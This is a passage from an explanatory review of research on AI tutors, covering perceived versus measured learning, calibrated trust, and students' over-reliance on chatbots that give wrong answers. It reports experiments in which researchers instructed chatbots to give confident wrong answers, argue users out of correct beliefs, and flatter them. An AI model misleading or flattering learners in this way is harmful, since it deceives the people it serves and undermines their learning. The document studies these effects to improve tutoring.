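Contractor and Reyes found a different mismatch among undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay, with or without access to AI. In the July 2026 revision of their paper, Contractor and Reyes report that students with access scored 6.7 percentage points higher on an unassisted test straight afterwards and 5.1 points higher about a week later (both 0.27 SD). The later difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.027).

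The estimates changed between versions. In Contractor and Reyes's March draft, based on 210 students instead of 211, the gains are 6.3 percentage points (0.25 SD) at first and 3.7 points (0.20 SD) a week later, though the introduction gives the later gain as 0.27 SD. The AI group scored higher on both tests in both versions, but the evidence that the gain lasted is stronger in the July revision.

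Before the first test, students rated their knowledge of the topic from 0 to 10. In the group without AI, the average rose from 1.56 before studying to 4.79 afterwards. The AI group's average ended up 0.02 points higher, which is no detectable difference. Students without AI raised their test scores by about 26 percentage points and their self-ratings by about 3.2 points. If ratings had risen with scores at the same rate in the AI group, its extra 6.7 percentage points would have added roughly 0.8 points to its self-rating.

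Part of that missing 0.8 may have come from cheating rather than learning. Students with AI access were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules during the first test, based on staff observations or the students' later admissions. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could explain up to about a third of the immediate gain. In their March draft, they used another method and estimated 40%. Cheating is a weaker explanation for the lead a week later, because students then answered different questions. There was probably a real gain, but a smaller one than the first test suggests.

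Students enjoyed the task 13% more with AI on average, an increase of 0.66 points from 5.22 out of 10. They may have enjoyed it more because they learned more, but they also spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching, which some people would prefer. They didn't feel noticeably more skilled or effective. A survey about enjoyment would therefore have favoured the AI group, even though a survey about knowledge would have shown no benefit.

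#### Asking about the effect directly

After the second test, Contractor and Reyes asked students to guess how many questions they had answered correctly and how many they would have answered correctly in the other group. Students who had been given AI access put its benefit at 3.8 percentage points on average, close to the estimated effect of 5.1. Students without access guessed 25.2 points, about five times the estimated effect.

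The students' sense of the gain depended on the question. Their ratings of their own knowledge didn't reflect it, but their average guess was nearly right when they had to compare two situations. Individual students may still have misjudged how much AI had helped them. Compared with the group without access, more of these students guessed that AI had made no difference and fewer guessed that it had made a very large one. They were also less accurate about other people, for whom they guessed a benefit of 10.6 points.

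Experience with AI may not correct the misjudgement. Contractor and Reyes themselves cite a 2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues in which experienced software developers expected AI tools to make them 24% faster. After using the tools, the developers believed they had worked about 20% faster, but they had actually been 19% slower.

Another result about students' beliefs is unreliable because the paper's March draft and July revision contradict each other. In the draft, students overestimated their scores on the second test, guessing between six and seven correct out of ten when the average was 4.9. In the revision, they underestimated their scores, guessing about 37% when the average was 51%. Until someone explains the reversal, neither figure is good evidence of overconfidence or underconfidence.

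#### Why one chatbot helped and another harmed

Students in both trials used an ordinary chatbot, but it helped the undergraduates and harmed the high-school students. Their tasks were different. The high-school students were supposed to learn by solving practice problems, which the chatbot could do for them. The undergraduates had to understand an unfamiliar topic, and 57% of those given access to ChatGPT used it to explain concepts. Contractor and Reyes compared 13 randomised experiments on AI and learning and found that losses often came from settings where AI could do the practice for the learner.

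They also used a language model to sort their own AI users by their chat logs. About half were "augmentation" users, who worked with the AI, and about a third were "automation" users, who had it do the work. Augmentation users outscored students without AI by 0.44 SD on the immediate test and by 0.29 SD a week later. Automation users outscored them by 0.33 SD and then 0.19 SD, and the later difference could easily be due to chance. Again, the students chose how to use the AI, so this comparison is only suggestive.

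Perceived usefulness hardly separates these two kinds of use. Among all the AI users, 88% said the AI had been somewhat or very helpful for the task. Even if the other 12% were all automation users, most automation users must still have called it helpful. They may have been right, since the task included an essay that the AI could write, but their ratings are little evidence of what they would remember.

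### Engagement and self-assessment

In some studies, what students report and what they learn improve together. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, ran a randomised trial in another Harvard physics course, comparing an active-learning class with an AI tutor they designed using research on teaching. Students learned more with the tutor and also reported feeling more engaged. Miller told the Harvard Gazette, in *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), that the result was "shocking, and super exciting" because the ordinary course was already very well taught.

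Kestin and Miller had both worked on the 2019 physics experiment, in which good teaching felt worse to students. Here, the better teaching was also more engaging. But the AI tutor was compared with an active class, a format that students in the earlier experiment had liked less than a lecture. The tutor may have seemed engaging partly because students could work through difficult material without the group work and interruptions they disliked. Engagement also differs from perceived learning, since a student can be absorbed in a lesson without believing that she has learned much from it.

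*Beyond Access*, a University of Tehran study by Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026), compared students' judgements with their scores more directly. It followed undergraduates through a four-week statistics course. One group practised without a language model, one used a chatbot freely, and one used the same chatbot after training in how to ask for hints, explanations and checks. After each topic, students rated their understanding from 1 to 10 and took a quiz without help. The researchers multiplied the rating by ten and subtracted the quiz score, so a positive gap meant overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence.

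By the fourth topic, students without the chatbot rated themselves 17 points above their quiz scores, and students who used it freely rated themselves 14 points below. The trained group's average was only 1 point below. Students with free access scored higher on the quiz than those without the chatbot (an average of 57 versus 50) but rated themselves lower (about 42 versus 68, calculated by adding the gaps to the quiz averages).

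This goes against a common worry that a chatbot will make students think they know more than they do. But the evidence is exploratory. Only 37 students remained in the analysis, and the researchers had balanced the original groups by hand instead of assigning students at random. They then moved four students between the two chatbot groups based on how those students had used the chatbot.

The scale is also a problem because multiplying a rating by ten assumes that a student who gives herself 7 out of 10 expects to score 70%, which she may not. A harder quiz would then make the same students look more overconfident. On the second topic, all three groups appeared underconfident. Across the course, 43% of ratings in the trained group were within ten points of the score, compared with 39% for free users and 33% for students without a chatbot, a modest spread for groups this small.

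Students had some idea of how well they knew the material. Across all groups, their topic ratings correlated at 0.62 with their quiz scores. On the final exam, the correlation was 0.90 for the trained group, 0.75 for those without the chatbot and 0.25 for those who used it freely. That last group had only about a dozen students, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7, and this result is not enough to conclude that free use leaves students unable to judge what they know.

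Even the high correlations don't show that students can judge how much a tutor has taught them. A student who knew probability before the course would rate her understanding highly and do well on the quiz, even if she had learned nothing. Amanlou and colleagues compared ratings with final scores, not with improvement. Similarly, in the Turkish experiment, students with better past grades correctly thought they had done better in the exam. Students can know that they are stronger than their classmates without knowing whether a chatbot, a textbook or a lecture would have taught them more.

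### Why the ratings can't simply be reversed

Students sometimes feel that they have learned less when they have learned more, but not always. A developer therefore can't find the best tutor by picking the one with the worst scores for perceived learning.

| Comparison | Unassisted test scores | What students reported |
|---|---|---|
| Active class against lecture (Deslauriers and colleagues) | Higher | Less learning |
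| GPT Base against textbook (Bastani and colleagues) | Lower | No clear difference in learning |
| GPT Tutor against textbook (Bastani and colleagues) | No clear difference | Better exam performance, more useful practice |
| AI access against no AI (Contractor and Reyes) | Higher | Same knowledge, more enjoyment |
| AI tutor against active class (Kestin and colleagues) | Higher | More engagement |

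Reversing the ratings would have given the right answer for the physics lectures but the wrong one for Kestin and colleagues' tutor, and the knowledge ratings at Middlebury showed no clear difference to reverse. Some of the disagreement between the studies in the table may also come from researchers asking different questions, since a student's enjoyment, her sense of what she knows and her guess at her exam score can each change without the others.

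Ratings can still help find problems. If students say a tutor is confusing, a developer should look at its explanations. But only an unassisted test would show whether the confusion was useful struggle or came from bad teaching.

The results in the table concern perceived learning, performance, usefulness, enjoyment and engagement, not trust. They don't establish that trust ratings fail in the same way, since trust in a tutor is partly a belief about whether its answers are correct. GPT Tutor had the teachers' solutions in its prompt, so students had good reason to trust its mathematics, but they were wrong to think it had improved their exam results.

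## Calibrated trust: matching confidence to the tutor's reliability

Calibrated trust is high where the tutor is reliable and low where it is not. A student with calibrated trust might believe a chatbot's account of photosynthesis but look up every reference it gives her. Researchers can check trust in a tutor's answers more easily than a feeling of having learned, because they can count how often the answers are correct.

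### The right amount of trust in the right places

The idea of calibrated trust comes from research on industrial machines. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes pilots who trusted an autopilot and failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320, and a cruise ship crew who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours. It also describes paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. More trust would have helped the mills but not the ship, so advising someone to trust a machine more, or to trust it less, is useless if they don't know how reliable it is.

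Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do, and trace the term to earlier work by Muir and by Lee and Moray. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's abilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. "Resolution" is their term for how finely a person's trust separates good performance from bad. Trust can also be specific to one function of a machine. Students in Bouyzourn and Birch's survey, for example, trusted ChatGPT more for coding than for citations.

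The difference between calibration and resolution matters in practice. Suppose a chatbot gives advice on 14 problems and is right on eight. One student correctly judges that it is right 57% of the time, but she can't tell which answers are right, so she accepts eight at random. On average, she will accept 4.6 of the eight right answers and reject 2.6 of the six wrong ones, making the right decision on 51% of the problems. Her classmate also accepts eight answers, but he picks the eight right ones and so makes the right decision on all 14 problems. A third student who accepted every answer would make the right decision on 57%, which is better than the first student did despite knowing the chatbot's error rate.

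A general trust question can't show this difference. Even the average trust rating is hard to interpret, because nobody can say which number on a seven-point scale is the correct amount of trust in a chatbot that is right eight times out of 14.

### An assistant that was wrong on six problems out of fourteen

Pitts and colleagues tested students with an assistant of exactly this quality. In their 2026 experiment, 432 undergraduates on computing courses at the University of Florida read 14 short pieces of Python code and worked out what each would print. A chatbot recommended an answer to each problem and explained its reasoning. The researchers wrote these recommendations in advance and put a deliberate error in six of them, such as a mistake about when a loop stops. Students could ask follow-up questions, which GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, answered.

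Students followed the assistant's advice 86% of the time when it was wrong and rejected it only 2.4% of the time when it was right. The average student followed about five of the six wrong recommendations, and there was about one rejection of correct advice for every five students. Afterwards, students rated their trust in the assistant at 5.0 out of 7 on average.

Students who reported more trust did worse. Appropriate reliance was measured as the share of problems on which a student accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice. Trust correlated with it at −0.42, and with the share of correct answers at −0.38. Each extra point of trust was associated with 3.65 percentage points less appropriate reliance, or about half a problem out of 14. Pitts and colleagues also checked whether moderate trust worked best, as it might if some students were gullible and others too dismissive, but they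 found no such peak. Scores fell fastest between low and moderate trust, then levelled off.

The 86% may overstate the assistant's influence. The researchers counted any answer that matched the recommendation as accepting it, so the figure includes students who would have made the same mistake alone. No group worked unaided, so the number of such students is unknown.

### How the error rate can reverse the result

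Trusting an assistant that is wrong on 43% of problems hurts students much more than trusting a good tutor would, so these correlations don't show that distrust generally makes students better at using AI.

Let *e* be the share of problems on which the tutor is wrong, *a* the share of its right advice that a student accepts, and *b* the share of its wrong advice that she rejects. If she finds the correct answer whenever she rejects a wrong one, then

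accuracy = (1 − *e*)*a* + *eb*.

The first term is the good advice she uses, and the second is the errors she catches. The averages from the Florida experiment (*e* = 6/14, *a* = 0.976 and *b* = 0.140) give 61.8%, which matches the average appropriate reliance Pitts and colleagues report. The share of correct answers was slightly lower, at 61.2%, because a student can reject one wrong answer and give another. Students would have scored 57% by accepting everything, so their judgement added less than five points.

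Now compare someone who accepts everything with an invented careful student, who accepts 85% of right advice and rejects 60% of wrong advice.

| Tutor's error rate | Accepts everything | Careful student |
|---|---|---|
| 6 in 14 (43%) | 57% | 74% |
| 1 in 5 (20%) | 80% | 80% |
| 1 in 14 (7%) | 93% | 83% |

The careful student does far better than the other student with the worst tutor and clearly worse with the best one. The two students do equally well when the tutor's error rate *e* equals (1 − *a*)/(1 − *a* + *b*), here 0.15/0.75, or 0.20. Below that rate, the right answers the careful student rejects outnumber the wrong ones she catches. A class of these two kinds of student would show a negative correlation between trust and accuracy with the worst tutor and a positive one with the best, even though the students behaved the same way with both.

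The sign of the correlation can therefore depend on how often the tutor errs. It flips only if cautious students also reject some good advice, because a student who catches errors without rejecting anything correct does better than one who believes everything at any error rate above zero. The Florida students rejected very little good advice, and for their average behaviour the crossing point is an error rate of about 15%, not 20%. Real tutors fall on both sides of that rate. GPT Base got about half of the Turkish practice problems wrong, whereas a rule-based tutor with carefully checked hints may make almost no mistakes.

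Students earned all of these scores while using the assistant. Pitts and colleagues didn't test them without it, so their experiment can't show whether students who trusted the assistant more also learned less Python.

### Does low trust come before or after catching errors?

Pitts and colleagues asked students about their trust in the assistant after the task. Students who had caught its mistakes by then had good reason to trust it less, so catching errors may have lowered their trust, rather than low trust leading them to look for errors. Either would produce a negative correlation between trust and catching errors, but making students more suspicious would help them only in the second case.

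An earlier pilot gives some support to the first explanation. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) gave 50 undergraduates a similar task with the same mix of good and bad advice, and asked about trust before and after. Students' trust in AI beforehand had no significant correlation with how much wrong advice they followed. Their trust in the chatbot afterwards correlated at 0.44 with following wrong advice and at −0.30 with appropriate reliance. However, the questions asked beforehand were about AI for programming in general, and with only 50 students a correlation below about 0.28 would not be significant, so the pilot could easily have missed a modest effect of prior trust.

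The pilot study also proposes a "false-confidence loop", in which each accepted answer makes a student more satisfied and trusting, and so less careful with the next one. This is plausible, but students were asked about their trust in the chatbot only once, at the end, which is not enough to show a loop.

#### The puzzle of AI literacy

In the larger experiment, students rated their own AI literacy, including their understanding of how AI systems work and where they fail. These ratings had a correlation of only 0.03 with appropriate reliance. The link between high trust and poor reliance was also steeper among students who rated their AI literacy highly. Students with high AI literacy (one SD above average) scored about four points better than those with low AI literacy (one SD below) when trust was one SD below average, but this advantage disappeared when trust was one SD above average.

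Pitts and colleagues suggest that even well-informed students may stop checking a system once they trust it. But the limited range of scores could also explain the result. By the published estimates, trusting students at both levels of literacy scored about 57%, the score a student would get by accepting all the advice. Since students almost never rejected good advice, scores could hardly fall further, which left little room for literacy to make a difference. The statistical evidence is also weak, because the researchers tested four traits this way and the result for AI literacy (*p* = 0.014) would narrowly miss 0.0125, the usual stricter threshold for four tests.

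### Following wrong answers to reasoning puzzles

In a study of adults, those with more trust were also more likely to follow bad advice. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people, using seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and to give the tempting wrong answer to others, with a confident explanation.

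In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71% when the chatbot was right and 32% when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Each additional standard deviation of trust in AI was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. Across all three experiments, people who trusted AI more also had a wider gap between their scores with right and wrong advice. Like Pitts and colleagues, Shaw and Nave measured trust after the task, so people who had noticed the errors may have lowered their ratings.

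Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance "cognitive surrender", but note that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice. In their own data, even a chatbot that was wrong about half the time helped on average. People with access to it scored about 51%, compared with 46% for people working alone. If behaviour stayed the same at other error rates, access would raise the average score until the chatbot was wrong about 64% of the time. Even poor advice helped on average because people did so badly alone, although it also led them to miss puzzles they could have solved.

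Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers by about 12 percentage points, and confidence didn't fall significantly among those who received more wrong answers. These people were solving puzzles, not studying, so the experiments are weak evidence about tutoring. But a student who becomes more confident whether or not the help is correct has no reason to check it.

### Why beginners struggle to calibrate

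To catch a tutor's mistake, a student usually needs to already know the fact the tutor got wrong, which may be exactly what she is trying to learn. If she isn't sure whether a Python loop over `range(5)` ends at 4 or 5, she can't judge an explanation that depends on it. A teacher, who doesn't need the explanation, would spot an error in it immediately.

Some answers are easier to check than to find. A pupil who can't solve *x*² − 5*x* + 6 = 0 can still put the chatbot's answers, 2 and 3, back into the equation and see that they work. A programmer can run the code the chatbot writes. Students have no such shortcut for checking an explanation of why a war began or why a method for solving equations works. Calibration should therefore be easiest for answers that students can check without understanding them.

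Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) argue in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* that calibrated trust requires a reasonably accurate picture of what a system can do and where it fails, and they conclude that schools should teach calibration. Their conclusion rests on argument rather than experiment, and the Florida results for AI literacy give some reason to doubt that general knowledge about AI will be enough.

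#### Learning from experience with a bad assistant

Students might learn how far to trust an assistant just by using it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with a language-model assistant. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

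Only some participants found out the correct answer after each conversation. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one they had been unsure about. In the third experiment, it was one they had answered correctly with 95% confidence on average, so the assistant had to talk them out of a correct answer.

| Fifth question | Told the correct answers? | Switched after four right conversations | Switched after four wrong conversations |
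|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant sure and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Participant sure and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

People who saw the correct answers adjusted to the assistant's record, though not completely, while people who didn't see them made no detectable adjustment. In the bottom row, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded slightly more people than the one that had always been right, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

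Trust also seemed to start high and fall, instead of being earned. In the fourth experiment, a language model persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in their first conversation, before it had any track record, while human advisers persuaded 50%.

People's survey answers sometimes reflected an assistant's reliability better than their behaviour did. Among people who never saw the correct answers in the second experiment, those whose assistant was always right reported fewer mistakes than the others did, but were no more likely to follow its advice. When people did see the correct answers, they rated the assistant that was always wrong at only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet still followed it on 61% of the final questions. So stated trust can reflect real differences between assistants. But when people in the second experiment didn't see the correct answers, they rated the best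 assistant's reliability at only 4.5 and the worst's at 3.9, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer comparing tutors by trust ratings might therefore be unable to tell which was more accurate if students couldn't find out when they had been misled.

These results probably exaggerate how easily an ordinary tutor would mislead people. The researchers had instructed the model to persuade, and participants earned nothing extra for being right. Each person had only five short conversations, all in one session, while a student might use the same tutor for a year. None of the experiments tested what participants remembered later.

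#### Confidence, knowledge and resistance

Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments and found that the assistant was more persuasive when it was right only if people were already confident. When someone was 50% confident in an answer, the assistant was almost equally persuasive whether it was right or wrong, but at 90% confidence it was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it was right. This is a problem for beginners, who often ask for help because they are unsure.

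The direct evidence that subject knowledge protects people is mixed, however. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability got more questions right at the start but were no better at resisting the assistant. In the pilot by Pitts and colleagues, students who rated their programming knowledge highly used the assistant more appropriately (a correlation of 0.37), but in the larger experiment the correlation was −0.04. Self-ratings may be too crude. Shaw and Nave gave people a timed reasoning test instead, and those with higher scores followed far fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers. But the test measured general ability, not subject knowledge, so the result doesn't show whether teaching a student more Python would make her better at judging advice about Python.

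Style may matter as well as substance. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing were about 2.5 times as high when the assistant's first message flattered them. The experiments didn't randomly assign flattery, so this doesn't show that it changed anyone's mind.

#### What feedback can do

The results for people who saw the correct answers suggest that feedback might help. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave randomly assigned some participants to learn after each puzzle whether they had been right, and to earn 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without money or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, 92% compared with 88%.

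Resolution improved, meaning people got better at telling good advice from bad rather than more suspicious of all advice. They received the money and the feedback together, so the experiment can't show which helped. Even with both, people followed more than half of the wrong answers.

Schools already mark students' work, but often days later, and the mark applies to the student's answer, not the tutor's. A student who gets a question wrong after a long conversation with an AI tutor may not remember whether she or the tutor made the mistake. Feedback would best help students judge how much to trust the tutor if it came quickly and showed which advice had been wrong.

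### Warnings and expressions of uncertainty

A simpler remedy is to warn students that the tutor can make mistakes, as many chatbots do in small print. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief tested this in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* with 252 seventh-graders at a school in Tokyo. The students practised systems of linear equations with a tutor that gave hints through a cartoon fox called Maddox. Within each class, the researchers randomly assigned students to see one of two messages. One said that Maddox could make mistakes and that students should think critically about its guidance. The other only asked them to read the guidance carefully.

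Pupils who saw the warning asked for more hints, 1.09 per step against 0.75, a difference of about a third of an SD. They made errors at about the same rate and took about as long as the other pupils. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that pupils warned about unreliable help may have wanted further hints to clarify ones they doubted, or may have become less sure of themselves. Some pupils could also have clicked through hints without thinking, which we can't rule out from these figures.

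The experiment can't show whether the warning helped anyone learn. Many pupils missed the final test because of unexpected class cancellations, so the researchers didn't report the results. It also can't show better calibration, because all the fox's hints were prewritten and correct. The best-calibrated pupil would have ignored the warning and trusted every hint. The researchers used only correct hints to isolate the effect of the message, but a tutor that sometimes errs would allow a fairer test.

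The accuracy formula shows why a general warning could backfire. Suppose it makes a student reject an extra share *d* of all advice, right and wrong alike. She loses (1 − *e*)*d* by rejecting good advice and gains *ed* by rejecting bad advice, so her accuracy changes by

(2*e* − 1)*d*.

This is negative whenever the tutor is right more than half the time. If a warning made her reject an extra 10% of the advice from a tutor that errs once in 14 problems, her score would fall by about 8.6 points. With such a tutor, a warning can raise her score only if it makes her check the advice and reject mainly the wrong parts. The warning might still lead her to learn more by doing the work herself, but the formula covers only assisted performance.

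A tutor that adds "I might be wrong" to every answer has the same weakness, because it doesn't help a student decide which answers to check. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led learners in science and technical subjects to adopt fewer wrong answers, but had mixed effects on learning. The study was quasi-experimental, so it lacked the full random assignment that would make the groups most comparable.

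Uncertainty would be more useful if the tutor expressed it mainly when it was wrong. Suppose a tutor gives 100 answers, seven of them wrong, and marks eight as doubtful, including six of the wrong ones. A student who rejected only the marked answers would make the right decision 97 times, compared with 93 if she accepted everything. But the tutor would need some way to recognise its likely errors. If it marked eight answers at random, she would do worse by rejecting them than by accepting everything.

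Li and colleagues also tested a chatbot that gave shorter answers. Learners who used it were better at spotting logical errors, perhaps because mistakes are easier to notice in a short argument. But they didn't consult other sources more often, so shorter answers may help less with mistakes that a learner can find only by looking something up.

Pitts and colleagues recommend another approach, in which students commit to an answer before they see the AI's, or give evidence for and against a recommendation before accepting it. They cite earlier studies in which similar steps reduced over-reliance, but they didn't test the idea themselves. Committing first would at least show a student where she and the tutor disagree, which gives her a better starting point for checking than a warning that applies to every answer.

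A student who doubts her tutor still has to learn the subject. Li and colleagues conclude that chatbots need more credible signals of uncertainty, and that designers must find a way to keep learners working on the material when they stop using the chatbot.

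## Relying too much and relying too little on a tutor

A student can rely too much on an AI tutor in two ways. She can believe something false that it tells her, or she can let its correct help replace work she needed to do herself. Suppose she has to add 3/4 and 1/6. If the tutor adds the top numbers and the bottom numbers to get 4/10, and she believes it, she learns a false rule and will lose marks whenever she uses it. If the tutor gives the right answer, 11/12, and explains every step, but she copies the answer without reading the steps, she still can't add fractions.

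A tutor that never made mistakes would solve only the first problem. It could make the second worse, since a student who expects mistakes has some reason to work through the steps herself. The two problems also need different tests. Researchers can detect misplaced belief by planting errors and counting how many students accept them, as Pitts and colleagues did with programming students. But a student who copied every correct answer and learned nothing would get a perfect score on their measure of appropriate reliance, so detecting the second problem requires testing students without the tutor.

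A student relies too little on a tutor when she rejects, or never asks for, help that would have been correct and useful.

### Believing a tutor's mistakes

Before their work on chatbots that express uncertainty, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) studied how well learners catch a chatbot's mistakes in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* They built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and planted factual errors in some of its answers. Stevens News, published by the university where Tiffany Li works, describes the study in *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems on a site resembling an online course. They could ask the chatbot for help at any time and check its answers in an online textbook or with a search engine. They could also report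 problems using a button under every reply, and earned a small bonus for doing so.

These conditions should have encouraged learners to check the chatbot's work, yet they had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. Learners who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right on average, compared with 60–66% for those whose chatbot made none.

Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it, so 15% is probably too low an estimate of how many noticed. The practice scores set an upper limit on that share. If learners who noticed an error scored as well as those who never met one, and everyone else scored zero, then 38% to 50% of learners must have noticed to produce the published averages. If the misled learners got anything right, the share was lower. So the errors misled at least half the learners, and probably more.

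The practice scores measure assisted performance, but Li and colleagues also report that undetected errors harmed learning outcomes and learners' confidence in their own ability. Their study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, though they would have to differ greatly to produce a gap of 30 points or more.

Learners gave understandable reasons for not checking the chatbot's answers. Some looked something up only when the chatbot contradicted what they already knew, a sensible habit for experts but a poor one for beginners. Others were new to the topic and assumed the chatbot knew better. Learners who trusted it less reported its errors more often, which fits the findings of Pitts and colleagues and of Shaw and Nave, but here too, catching errors may have lowered their trust.

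People with little experience of chatbots and non-native English speakers were less likely to report the chatbot's errors. The errors hurt performance on the practice problems more for women and for people who knew less about the subject. Li told Stevens News that teachers might wait to introduce chatbots until students have learned the basics.

Much younger learners did better at spotting a robot's mistakes. In *When the robotic Maths tutor is wrong*, Helal, Holthaus and colleagues took a humanoid robot called Pepper into an English primary school. The robot put maths questions to 77 pupils in Years 3 to 5, then read out answers written by GPT-3.5, about half of them wrong or partly wrong. Pupils wrote down their own answer before hearing the robot's, then rated the robot's answer on a row of five faces. They marked 72% of the wrong answers as wrong and 76.5% of the right ones as right.

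Partly right answers were harder to judge, and pupils marked only about a third of them as wrong. In some partly right answers, GPT-3.5 had reached the correct result but explained it badly, which matters for tutoring because a student is supposed to learn from the explanation.

Pupils caught 81% of the robot's wrong answers when their own answer was right and, according to the published counts, 64% when their own answer was wrong. The second figure is surprisingly high, but a pupil can mark the robot wrong simply because they disagree with it. If the pupil has written 12, the robot says 15 and the true answer is 14, the pupil gets credit for spotting a mistake without knowing how to do the sum.

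The gap between 72% and 15% may reflect the two groups' different tasks. The pupils had to judge every answer, and after each mistake the robot apologised and gave the right one, so they soon had reason to expect more mistakes. The questions also came from the Year 3 curriculum, which the older pupils had presumably covered. The statistics learners were studying something new and had to decide for themselves when to be suspicious, as a student using a tutor at home would. Writing an answer first may have helped the pupils, but they all did so, so the study can't show how much it helped. Helal and colleagues also didn't test what the pupils knew afterwards.

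### Letting correct help replace effort

Correct help does harm when it replaces the thinking that an exercise was meant to train. The clearest example is still the Turkish experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which students with an ordinary chatbot did better in practice but worse in the exam. A University of Maryland trial with more than twice as many students seems to show something similar, but it is much harder to interpret.

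In the autumn of 2025, Liu and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors would add a "virtual study assistant" to their course pages. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew on materials each instructor selected. By default it answered questions directly, but instructors could switch it to a tutor mode that guided students towards an answer. The trial covered 2,379 students in subjects from the sciences to the humanities.

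The drop of 0.37 SD in final grades, mentioned earlier, comes from comparing sections of the same course. Across all courses the drop was 0.29 SD, with a *p*-value below 0.10, which is weaker evidence than researchers usually ask for. The abstract of the October 2026 version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gives only the larger figure. Students with access also used the course website on fewer days, and their recorded participation, which includes quizzes, assignments and discussion posts, fell by 0.90 SD. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to university as for other students.

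Students asked the assistant for information, explanations or solutions in about 73.8% of requests, for practice or test preparation in 11.3%, and for feedback on their own work in only 0.7%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have displaced learning activities already in the course.

#### Could so little use do so much damage?

Low use of the assistant weakens that explanation. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access ever opened it, and about 40% of those had a single session. Most use came from one or two science and technology courses. Only two instructors had tutor mode on at the end of the term, so the trial mostly tested a chatbot that gave answers. Bartanen, an education professor, argues that such large effects from so little use "lack face validity".

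Some arithmetic supports this. If access affected only the 15% who used the assistant, their grades would have had to fall by about 1.9 SD (0.29/0.15) to lower the average for everyone by 0.29 SD. That would take a student from the middle of the class to about the 3rd percentile. Their participation would have had to fall by around 6 SD, which is not believable for a tool that many of them opened only once.

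So if the effects are real, access must have changed something for students who never used the assistant. An official chatbot on the course page might have made students feel freer to use ChatGPT, or instructors might have taught differently because they expected the chatbot to answer questions. Students in both groups could already use other AI tools, as Palmer (2026) notes in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, so the trial tested the effect of adding one chatbot, not the effect of having any AI at all.

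The result could also be due to chance. The trial had thousands of students, but Liu and colleagues randomised the instructors, of whom there were only 30. Instructors decide how strictly to mark and how many online quizzes to set. If a few strict markers happened to get the assistant, the assistant group's grades would be lower however students used it. Comparing sections of the same course reduces this problem but can't remove it.

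The Maryland homework results also fit poorly with over-reliance. If students had been getting the assistant to do their work, their homework scores should have risen, as practice scores did in Turkey, but the effects were either negative or too small to detect. And asking for an explanation may be a good use of a tutor, as it seemed to be in Contractor and Reyes's experiment.

Jennifer King Rice, the provost, who requested and co-wrote the study, told Palmer, "We don’t have clear findings from the study." The university has held off on offering the assistant more widely, which seems right because the trial gives no reason to expect a benefit. But the results are only weak evidence that correct help made students lazy. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* tested a similar tool in an introductory marketing course and found no significant effect on performance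 and no relation between performance and how often students used the tool.

#### When students had nothing to copy

Unrestricted access to a chatbot that answers questions doesn't always reduce students' effort. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook. One group had only the text. Another could also use a GPT-4 tutor throughout, and a third had to read alone for ten minutes before the tutor became available. Everyone then took a 25-question test without the book or the tutor.

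Students with a tutor scored 0.23 SD higher than those with only the text. Those with unrestricted access to the tutor scored 0.34 SD higher, while those who had to read first scored 0.13 SD higher, too little to rule out chance. The researchers had expected the group that read first to do best, because its members couldn't use the tutor to avoid the reading. The difference between the two tutored groups was borderline (*p* = 0.066), and the students who read first had ten minutes less with the tutor, which could explain some of the difference.

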